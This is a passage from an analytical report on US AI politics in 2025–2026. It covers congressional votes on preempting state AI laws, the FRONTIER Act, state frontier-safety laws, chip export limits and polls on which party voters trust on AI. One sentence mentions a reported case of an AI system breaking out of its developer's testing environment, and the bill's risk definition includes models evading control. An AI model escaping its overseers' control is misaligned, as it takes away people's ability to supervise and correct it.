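
Public records show how members of Congress voted and which bills they sponsored, but their reasons are harder to find. Pollsters ask everyone the same question, whereas legislators usually vote on packages that party leaders have assembled, and the AI provisions may have little effect on their votes.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The most direct evidence is a roll call, the record of how each member voted. As with polls, the party difference is the share of Democrats voting yes minus the share of Republicans voting yes. This difference is most informative when the vote concerns a single question. A large bill has hundreds of provisions, and members who dislike one of them may still vote for the whole bill. On procedural votes, such as a vote to end debate, some members vote yes because they want the chamber to consider a bill that they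 later oppose. The majority party's leaders also control most of what reaches the floor, and they tend to avoid votes that would split their own members.

A vote on an amendment can isolate one provision, so it is usually better evidence of what members think about that provision than a vote on final passage. The timing of the vote also matters, because members have less reason to vote their true preference when they already know which side will win.

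Members of Congress risk little by sponsoring a bill, since most bills never come to a vote. Sponsorship is good evidence of what members want to be known for, but weaker evidence of what they would pass. Sponsors also deliberately recruit cosponsors from the other party. If three House Republicans sponsor an AI safety bill, that shows some Republicans are willing to back it in public, but not what the other 200 or so think.

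Some provisions never reach a vote. When negotiators merge the House and Senate versions of a bill, they add and drop text in private, and no member has to go on record. Press reports about who lobbied whom may then be the only evidence of which party wanted what.

### The 2025 moratorium

The House voted first, passing the Republican budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. The bill contained the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, along with tax cuts and changes to Medicaid. All 212 Democrats who voted were against it, and Republicans favored it by 215 to 2, with one more voting "present". The party difference was therefore −99 points, but almost none of it had to do with AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted yes, wrote on X in June that she had not known the moratorium was in the bill. She called the moratorium a violation of states' rights and said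 she would have voted no had she known.

In the Senate, Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a bill without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Its rules exclude provisions with no real effect on the budget, so a plain ban on state AI laws was vulnerable. The Senate version instead required states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted certain federal funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for extending internet access. The Markup reported that the condition covered $500 million, but Senator Maria Cantwell argued that the text of 25 June still put $42 billion at stake, according to the Senate Commerce Committee.

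On 30 June, Cantwell first proposed deleting the provision, in an amendment with Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. After Blackburn's compromise with Cruz failed, Cantwell offered the same amendment with Blackburn. With two Democratic sponsors, it could have looked like an ordinary attack on the president's budget, and Blackburn's sponsorship made it easier for Republicans to support. A count of sponsors by party would therefore have made the same policy look partisan the first time and bipartisan the second.

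Cruz then gave up on the moratorium. In *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*, Hendrix (2025) quotes a Politico report that a "visibly frustrated Cruz" blamed outside interests and urged senators to remove it. Cruz voted against his own plan, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. If the two independents who sit with the Democrats count as Democrats, the party difference was

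47/47 − 52/53 = 100% − 98.1% = 1.9 percentage points.

In votes involving the moratorium held within six weeks of each other, the parties differed by 99 points in the House and by less than 2 in the Senate. The Senate figure is more informative because senators were voting on the moratorium alone, but it still overstates how far the parties agreed.

All 47 Democrats favored removal, so Cantwell and Blackburn needed only four Republican votes. If exactly four Republicans had voted for the amendment, it would have passed 51 to 49, with the same effect on state laws but a 92-point difference between the parties. Once Cruz had told his colleagues to drop the provision, a Republican who liked it had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Such a vote could also have been awkward at home, since 17 Republican governors had opposed the moratorium. Cruz was among the 52 Republicans who voted for removal,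 even though he did not want that outcome, and the roll call can't show how many others did the same.

Many opponents also had reasons unrelated to the dangers of advanced AI. In her statement after the vote, Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. Blackburn, who wanted to protect children and creators, represents Tennessee, where the music industry wants protection against AI copies of singers' voices. Others, like Greene, objected on behalf of the states. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress both opposed the moratorium, as one would expect if it conflicted with several unrelated principles.

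### The case for a single national rule

A senator could have supported the moratorium while taking the risks of AI seriously. A developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so fifty legislatures can each set rules for the same product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills introduced by state legislators in 2025, of which 131 were enacted (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The group's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent rules cost small firms the most. He cited an example from online safety, where laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican,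 says a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave the United States behind China (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

The trade group's chief economist also estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, so it is weak evidence. The argument about conflicting rules is stronger and doesn't depend on the estimate.

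The argument supports a national standard better than it supports the 2025 moratorium, which came with no federal rules. The lack of such rules was a large part of Blackburn's objection.

### Preemption after the vote

Supporters of preemption tried again within months, through the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. That attempt failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Negotiators left the provision out, so members never had to vote on it. The same bill also lost the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American companies first claim on advanced chips before they could go to China. The chipmaker Nvidia had lobbied to remove it, with support from the White House, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican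 who championed the measure, had been at odds with a Republican White House, but no roll call showed how many Republicans agreed with him.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also denied states with "onerous" AI laws any BEAD broadband money not used to build networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a similar condition on broadband money. Democrats and some of Trump's MAGA allies opposed the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Republican opposition thus appears narrower than in the Senate vote, when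 52 of 53 Republicans voted to remove the condition, which is another reason to doubt that all 52 held a firm view about state authority.

In a legislative framework published on 20 March 2026, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comment on a statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. The White House's request for legislation suggests that it also saw limits to what it could do alone. These actions are good evidence of what Trump wanted, but they don't show how Republicans in Congress would vote.

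### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. In exchange, large developers would have had to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits. Three members of each party backed the draft.

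The draft's three Democratic sponsors were clearly not speaking for their whole party. Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours, as Tech Times reported. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, said she would applaud serious regulation of dangerous AI but would not accept limits on the states. A safety group objected instead that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

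The six members who wrote the draft then split it into smaller bills. Eleven of these cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The safety rules became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the six introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

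The bill's duties increase with a developer's size. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model's abilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
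| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Give a licensed outside organization continuing access to assess its safety measures |

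The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone develop or release a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control.

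If such a risk is imminent, the secretary of commerce could order a company to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final order 90 days, though the secretary could renew a final order after making a new finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the provisional order. Violating an order could cost the company up to $10 million a day.

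These are binding safety rules, and they would let the federal government stop a company from developing a model. Three Republicans sponsored them, which is some of the best evidence in Congress that binding rules can attract support from both parties. But the sponsors gave different reasons in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Houchin cited a disclosure, only days old, that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stressed that the bill would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape". Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step. Franklin and Subramanyam might disagree about a stricter version.

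The sponsors also agreed at first on overriding some state laws. Section 9 of the July bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. It targeted the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules for users of AI, their protections for minors and their control over what state agencies buy. Both Democrats and Republicans defended this. Trahan praised "a single, clear national standard", and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, preferred uniform rules to a "fifty-state patchwork".

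Trahan changed her position on 19 November, little more than two weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers. Her revised outline replaced Section 9 with floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes and that she might go ahead without him.

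If Trahan introduces the new version without Obernolte or another Republican, its sponsors will all be Democrats. That would look like a party split over AI safety, though the disagreement may be mainly over state law. Obernolte may also dislike the added duties, and it will be hard to tell which explanation is right until he says which changes he rejects. If he reintroduces the July version, that would help answer the question by showing that he still supports binding rules.

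Under floor preemption, companies could still face many different state laws, as long as each was stricter than the federal one, which is what the industry wanted preemption to prevent. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter, and that could be difficult if a state demanded faster incident reports but less thorough audits than federal law.

Proposals in Congress to override state AI law have become much narrower since 2025. The first would have halted state AI regulation in general for ten years. The June 2026 draft covered only laws on building models, and only for three years. The July bill covered three subjects, and Trahan's November outline would displace only weaker state laws. The federal duties offered in return grew from none to audits and emergency orders. Legislators from both parties have backed at least some of these changes, and only Trahan's outline still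 lacks a Republican partner.

### Cross-party and one-party bills

The table below compares some of the main federal proposals. Its columns list leading sponsors or prominent backers rather than every supporter.

| Proposal | Main effect | Democratic caucus | Republicans | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports and emergency orders for frontier developers | Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam | Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin | In a House committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
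| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal testing of advanced AI before release | Blumenthal | Hawley | Introduced September 2025; not law |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Legal liability for hacking by AI agents | Murphy | Hawley | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on releasing superintelligent AI, and a pause on advanced development until a new agency exists | Sanders, Casar, Khanna | None in the lead | Introduced September 2026; not law |
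| Data center moratorium | Halt on new data centers | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | None in the lead | Not law |
| Three chip export bills | Tighter limits on China's access to AI chips and chipmaking tools | Warren | Banks, McCormick | Cleared for the final defense bill; not yet passed |
| Permitting bill | Faster federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects | Heinrich, Whitehouse | Capito, Lee | Passed the Senate; sent to the House |

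Bills that have not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

Three of the proposals would impose safety rules or liability and are led by members of both parties. However, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, leads two of them, so counting bills makes Republican support look broader than it is. Four Republicans lead the three bills: Hawley and the three who sponsored the FRONTIER Act. By November that bill had gained supporters, reaching 11 co-sponsors across both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

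Only the two proposals without Republican leaders would ban or pause something. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, leads both with allies on the left of the party. Other Democrats have preferred narrower measures, so the Sanders bills don't represent the party as a whole. Mark Warner of Virginia, for instance, proposed a federal process for testing and verifying AI models. The absence of Republican leaders also doesn't prove that Republican voters would reject a ban. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, most of them preferred a ban to no regulation.

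House members from both parties also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran lead it, and it has more than two dozen members, Lau and colleagues report. The caucus adds a few Republicans to those willing to be associated with AI safety. Joining doesn't commit members to a particular rule, so it is weaker evidence than sponsoring a bill.

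### Chip exports and the defense bill

Limits on selling AI chips to China have come closer to becoming law than the safety bills have. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding three measures to the final defense bill, according to Eastland. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, and equally powerful chips, for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Banks and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, support the effort. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said they favored adding chip restrictions.

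Congress had given way to Nvidia on this subject only a year before. Trump has said that China should not have Blackwell chips, so Republicans could support the measures without rejecting his stated position.

A former Republican congressman opposed the restrictions in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), arguing that they would push foreign customers toward Chinese suppliers. He had voted in 1998 for strict limits on satellite exports, which he said led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts.

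The agreement on chips is mainly about China. A legislator can want to keep advanced chips from a rival so that American companies can build more powerful AI first. Support for export controls is therefore weak evidence of support for safety rules at home. Republican voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey were likewise more supportive than Democrats of export limits but less supportive of a ban.

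### The permitting votes

Less than a week after the November elections, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to take up the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would speed up federal approval of power plants, pipelines and transmission lines. The bill matters to AI because data centers need electricity. Its four main authors were two Democrats and two Republicans, and Trump supported it, according to WOKV's *Senate advances sweeping energy legislation in first major action since midterm elections*.

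That first vote only moved the bill forward. Alaska Native News' *Days After Midterm Blowout, 22 Democrats Join GOP to Advance ‘Massive Giveaway’* lists 22 members of the Democratic caucus who voted yes. By the time the Senate passed the bill on 19 November, by 62 to 33, only 15 were still in favor and 31 were opposed, according to Johansson (2026), in *Senate Permitting Bill*. Republicans voted for it by 47 to 2. The party difference on passage was

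15/46 − 47/49 = 32.6% − 95.9% = −63.3 percentage points.

It had been about −50 points on the first vote. The bill was bipartisan in that it had authors and votes from both parties, but two-thirds of the Democrats who voted on passage opposed it.

Even this large difference is poor evidence of a partisan divide over data centers. Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, objected that the bill could make data centers easier to build and power, but he also worried about clean water, fossil fuels and tribal rights, according to CBS News' *Senate passes bipartisan permitting reform bill designed to boost energy projects*. Supporters said the bill would make data centers pay for the energy they use, so a senator worried about electricity bills could have voted either way. Ron Wyden, also of Oregon, wanted a vote on an amendment banning data centers from public lands. A roll call on that amendment alone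 would have been a much better test of whether senators divide by party on the issue.

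## State laws and the divisions inside each party

State legislatures have gone further than Congress in regulating frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Together, these laws essentially create a national framework, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states. However, many Republicans voted for these laws, a Democratic governor had vetoed California's first such bill, and Republicans in Florida and Utah disagreed with each other over their own states' AI rules.

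### How Republicans voted on the three laws

Roll calls on these bills are easier to interpret than most votes in Congress, because each bill deals with AI developers and little else. The California totals in the table below come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the Assembly members who voted yes. The Illinois totals come from Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). The description of the New York Senate's vote on the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes from Andrews's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*.

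When no party breakdown of a vote is available, the number of seats each party holds still limits how the vote could have split. In the Illinois House, for example, 110 members voted yes and Democrats hold 78 seats, so at least 32 yes votes came from Republicans.

| Law and chamber | Final vote | Republicans in favor | Democratic seats (votes needed to pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, Assembly, September 2025 | 59–7 | 4 of 20 | 60 (41) |
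| California SB 53, Senate, September 2025 | 29–8 | Probably 2 at most, of 10 | 30 (21) |
| New York RAISE Act, Senate, June 2025 | "Near-unanimous" | Most of 22 | 41 (32) |
| New York RAISE Act, Assembly, June 2025 | Passed | At least 2 of 47 cosponsored it | 103 (76) |
| Illinois SB 315, House, May 2026 | 110–0 | At least 32 of 40 | 78 (60) |
| Illinois SB 315, Senate, May 2026 | 52–5 | At least 12 of 19 | 40 (30) |

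Democrats had enough seats to pass all three laws alone, so Republicans could not have stopped them by voting no. The Republican yes votes are good evidence of what Republicans were willing to support in public, but weaker evidence of what they would pass with a majority.

Illinois Republicans helped write their state's law. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, objected in committee that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from serving as an outside auditor, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The sponsors then clarified who could conduct audits and what they should include, moved a deadline from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that the law created no civil liability. Senate Republicans, the AI company Anthropic, a safety group and the state's emergency agency had asked for changes, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful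 AI Models Advances*.

The Illinois law requires yearly independent audits, which no other state had required. Duball and White (2026) write in *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* that it might be the strictest of the state laws. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies it regulates, supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. That is likely one reason it won so many Republican votes despite its strictness, since a pro-business Republican could vote for it without opposing the leading developers. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, remained worried that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without a national standard to follow.

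In the California Assembly, four of the 20 Republicans voted for the final bill: Diane Dixon, Jeff Gonzalez, Natasha Johnson and Kate Sanchez. Seven members voted no, so at least nine of the other 16 Republicans did not vote. Not voting has the same effect as voting no, because a bill needs 41 yes votes regardless of how many members vote, but it leaves no record of opposition.

An earlier California vote shows much less bipartisan support for AI safety rules than it seems to. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, and the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists all ten Republican senators in favor. But the bill was then mainly about protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and creating CalCompute, a public computing cluster. Its subject line still named those two topics in July, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's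 *CalCompute* (2025) shows. The duty to publish safety plans was added later, and when the bill returned to the Senate in September, eight senators, probably all Republicans, voted against it. The committee's September analysis still gave the Senate vote as 37 to 0, which could lead a reader to think that every Republican senator had endorsed safety rules for frontier developers.

In New York, by contrast, the bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was already about frontier safety. Its Assembly cosponsors included the Republicans Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). The law firm Fisher Phillips wrote in *New York Poised to Enact First-of-Its-Kind AI Safety Law* that the bill had "broad bipartisan support." City & State (2025) reported that legislators passed it despite intense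 last-minute lobbying by technology companies.

### Republicans in the states and the White House

Seventeen of the 27 Republican governors then in office opposed the 2025 moratorium. Their opposition shows that Republicans outside Washington were willing to resist a plan their party's leaders in Congress backed. It isn't strong evidence that they wanted AI safety rules, because governors of either party lose power when Congress overrides state law.

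Ron DeSantis of Florida is clearer evidence, because he wanted Florida to have its own AI rules. He opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws and promoted an AI "bill of rights" that would have placed safeguards on the industry. The bill failed, according to Politico's *Poll*, a May 2026 article on divisions among Republicans. Republicans hold large majorities in both chambers of Florida's legislature, so Democrats could not have blocked it.

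Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, introduced an AI safety bill that would also have required transparency from the industry. The Trump administration told Republicans in the state that it categorically opposed the bill, which did not become law. Fiefia complained of "an unelected federal bureaucrat" discouraging states from dealing with their own problems. Some Trump supporters blamed David Sacks, then his AI adviser, for an approach they considered too friendly to large technology companies.

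The White House would have had less influence over a Democratic sponsor. Republican legislators in Utah depend on Republican voters' support and may want federal help, and they risk losing both if they ignore a warning from a Republican president. That could make AI safety laws harder to pass in Republican states than in Democratic ones, even if the legislators' own views are similar.

### The populist and pro-industry arguments

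Populist Republicans distrust large technology companies. They argue that these companies threaten workers, children and local communities, and that states need to act because Congress hasn't. Blackburn said in the Senate that states were "standing in the gap to protect vulnerable Americans from harm". DeSantis and Fiefia also defended their states' right to act.

The White House and its allies believe that Chinese dominance of AI would itself pose a catastrophic risk, so they want the government to remove obstacles to development and help build infrastructure. Pro-industry Republicans in Congress also argue that conflicting state rules slow American companies.

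The China argument is stronger against some rules than others. A law that kept a finished model off the market could delay a company by months, while a requirement to publish a safety plan would slow it much less, especially if it already has one. *S. 8828*, a 2026 New York State Senate bill to rewrite the RAISE Act, says in its findings that major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily. This makes it hard to argue that disclosure alone would cause the United States to lose its lead. It also somewhat weakens the case for these laws, because the largest companies were already doing much of what the laws require.

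The populist argument doesn't lead directly to frontier safety laws. A rule about biological weapons doesn't help a worker who loses her job to AI or a parent worried about chatbots. A populist Republican could sincerely want to restrain AI companies and still have little interest in a bill like SB 53.

### Trump's voters

Politico's poll divided Trump's 2024 voters into those who identify with his MAGA movement and those who don't. Across both groups, only 13% said the government should leave AI to the market, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out. The second option leaves much to the companies, so the poll is better evidence that Trump voters want some government role than that they want binding rules.

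The clearest division was over safety and speed. Among non-MAGA Trump voters, 54% put safe and well-regulated AI first even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to develop AI as fast as possible. If each group had 500 respondents and the design effect was 1.5, the margin of error on the 12-point difference in support for safety would be about ±7.5 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. On jobs, 51% of non-MAGA voters expected AI to eliminate more than it creates, compared with 42% of MAGA voters.

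In these results, MAGA voters were less inclined than other Trump voters to put safety ahead of speed, even though some of the movement's prominent figures attack AI companies. That doesn't fit the idea that MAGA is the populist wing on AI. Loyalty to Trump, who favors rapid development, may explain the voters' position.

Party still mattered more on a question about the administration's record. Fifty-five percent of MAGA voters, 43% of other Trump voters and 26% of Kamala Harris voters thought it had done enough to keep the United States ahead in AI. The two groups of Trump voters differed by 12 points, and non-MAGA Trump voters and Harris voters differed by 17.

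The parties barely differed on which level of government should regulate AI, and polls disagree about which party more often prefers the federal government. Politico found that 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Harris voters preferred it. Annenberg's spring survey had found Democrats more likely to prefer federal leadership. The two polls defined their groups differently, but a firm partisan divide over state authority would probably have appeared in both.

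Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters were not persuaded that no regulation was best. He also thought they did not want to "shut the whole thing down". That leaves room for a Republican politician to support moderate rules but gives little encouragement to one who wants a ban.

### Democrats who narrowed their own rules

Democratic politicians disagree more about how much to regulate AI than about whether to regulate it. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required companies to test their largest models and disclose how they would prevent people from using them to, for example, shut down the electric grid or help build chemical weapons, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. Governor Gavin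 Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill after critics called its mandates heavy-handed.

Newsom then asked a group of experts to propose a framework, and they published their final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out their recommendations. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. His office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), gave innovation as much prominence as public safety.

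New York's Democrats also weakened their law. An early draft from the New York State Senate would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. It would also have required yearly independent audits and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Legislators removed protections for whistleblowers before the final vote, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act on 19 December 2025, but S. 8828 then proposed replacing its entire text. The new version relies on disclosure instead of a ban on release, and its maximum fines are $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of those in the early draft.

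The rewrite weakened some provisions but added others. It would create a state office to receive reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and publish a yearly report on them. The largest developers would have to fund the office and send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

Democrats have disagreed more over rules that cover many ordinary businesses. In 2024 Colorado passed an act against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it with reservations, and the legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. In 2025 Polis vetoed a bill to stop landlords from using shared algorithms to set rents. New York's Senate passed a bill on discrimination in AI the same month it passed the RAISE Act, but the Assembly, where Democrats also have a large majority, did not pass the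 discrimination bill. In 2024 Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, threatened to veto a broad AI bill from his own party. By 2026, Duball and White reported, Connecticut was one of three states close to completing major AI or privacy legislation.

A likely explanation is that a law on discrimination affects employers, banks and landlords in every legislator's district, while a frontier safety law affects only a handful of large companies. SB 1047 is an exception, since it applied only to the largest models and California's governor still vetoed it. But many of those companies are based in California, so he had unusual reason to worry about driving them away.

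Democrats in Congress are further apart. Sanders and his allies propose bans and pauses, while Trahan and Peters sponsored the FRONTIER Act with Republicans. Most Democrats have avoided choosing between these positions. They objected to federal safeguards weaker than state laws, and many preferred to wait to see whether they would win back power in November 2026, Politico reported.

### Party, faction or level of government

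Party predicted Illinois legislators' votes on SB 315 less accurately than assuming that everyone voted yes. That assumption gets five of the 167 votes wrong, while assuming that Democrats voted yes and Republicans voted no gets at least 44 wrong. Party was the better predictor in the California Assembly if all seven no votes there came from Republicans. In that case, predicting by party gets four of 66 votes wrong, compared with seven for assuming that everyone voted yes.

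Most of the other cases involve a single politician or a bill that never became law, so there are no votes to count. They can still provide a rough test of three simple rules. The party rule is that Democrats support AI regulation and Republicans oppose it. The faction rule is that populist Republicans and safety-minded Democrats support it, while politicians in either party who put competitiveness first oppose it. The level rule is that state officials support state AI regulation and federal officials oppose it.

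| Case | Position taken | Party rule | Faction rule | Level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom on SB 1047 | Vetoed it | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Newsom on SB 53 | Signed it | Right | Wrong | Right |
| DeSantis on Florida's AI bill of rights | Promoted it | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Florida's Republican legislature on the same bill | Did not pass it | Right | Unclear | Wrong |
| Fiefia on Utah's safety bill | Introduced it | Wrong | Unclear | Right |
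| The White House on the same bill | Opposed it | Right | Right | Right |
| Illinois House Republicans on SB 315 | At least 32 of 40 in favor | Wrong | Unclear | Right |
| California Assembly Republicans on SB 53 | 4 of 20 in favor | Right | Unclear | Wrong |

Party predicts four of the eight cases correctly, no better than a coin toss, and level of government predicts five. Faction has the best rate, with three correct out of four, but it gives no clear prediction in the other four cases. The eight are contested cases rather than a random sample, and the one-case difference between party and level of government means very little.

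Faction also has an unfair advantage as an explanation, since it is easy to call DeSantis a populist on AI just because he wanted to regulate it. A fair test would assign politicians to factions before the vote, for example by using their earlier votes on social media or competition law.

None of the three rules can explain both of Newsom's decisions, because he belonged to the same party, faction and level of government when he vetoed one frontier safety bill in 2024 and signed the next in 2025. The main difference was in the bills. Content probably matters in Illinois too, where Republicans obtained changes and leading developers approved of the result. It may be more useful to know how strict a bill is and whether the companies accept it than to know a politician's party.

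Party better predicts which states pass these laws. Democratic legislatures passed all three, while DeSantis's and Fiefia's bills failed in states that Republicans control. Because the majority party's leaders decide which bills get a vote, Republicans in those states may never get to vote on a bill like SB 315, which most Illinois Republicans supported.

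## Party trust, campaign money and the 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they held at least 259 of the 435 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. They also gained six governorships for a total of 30, their first majority since 2011. Many of the winners had campaigned against data centers or technology companies, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping them win. The evidence indicates that Democrats gained an advantage on data centers, but neither party gained a clear advantage on AI overall, and prices and Trump explain much more of the result.

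### Which party voters trust on AI

Neither party held a consistent lead on AI in polls from the autumn of 2026, which suggests that neither owns the issue. A New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans 2 points ahead, within the margin of error (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). An AP-NORC poll later the same month put Democrats 2 points ahead. In October, a poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, gave Democrats a 9-point lead (*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling*, 2026).

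| Poll | Trust Democrats | Trust Republicans | Chose neither side | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% | −2 |
| AP-NORC, late September | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, and nearly 20% both equally | 2 |
| Navigator Research, 1–5 October | 32% | 23% | 44% neither or unsure | 9 |

The New York Times/Siena and AP-NORC polls found a similar balance between the parties. Among people who named a party, 49% named the Democrats in the first poll and 52% in the second. The overall results look very different because 82% of people named a party in the first poll, compared with 44% in the second.

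When pollsters offer only two parties, a voter who knows nothing about either one's AI policy can still name the party she usually votes for. Her answer then measures party loyalty more than any judgment about AI. She could choose "neither" if pollsters offered it. The two-party question therefore makes two large camps look nearly tied on AI, when many of the people in them have no real preference. "Neither" is also an imperfect measure, because some people choose it to show disgust with politics in general.

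Navigator asked about several issues in the same way, which helps separate the two. The share who trusted neither party or were unsure was 44% on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. General disgust with politics would have raised all three. Even among Democrats and Republicans, only about half of each group thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, according to an AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times. The campaign doesn't seem to have settled the matter, since 43% still trusted neither party in an election-day poll.

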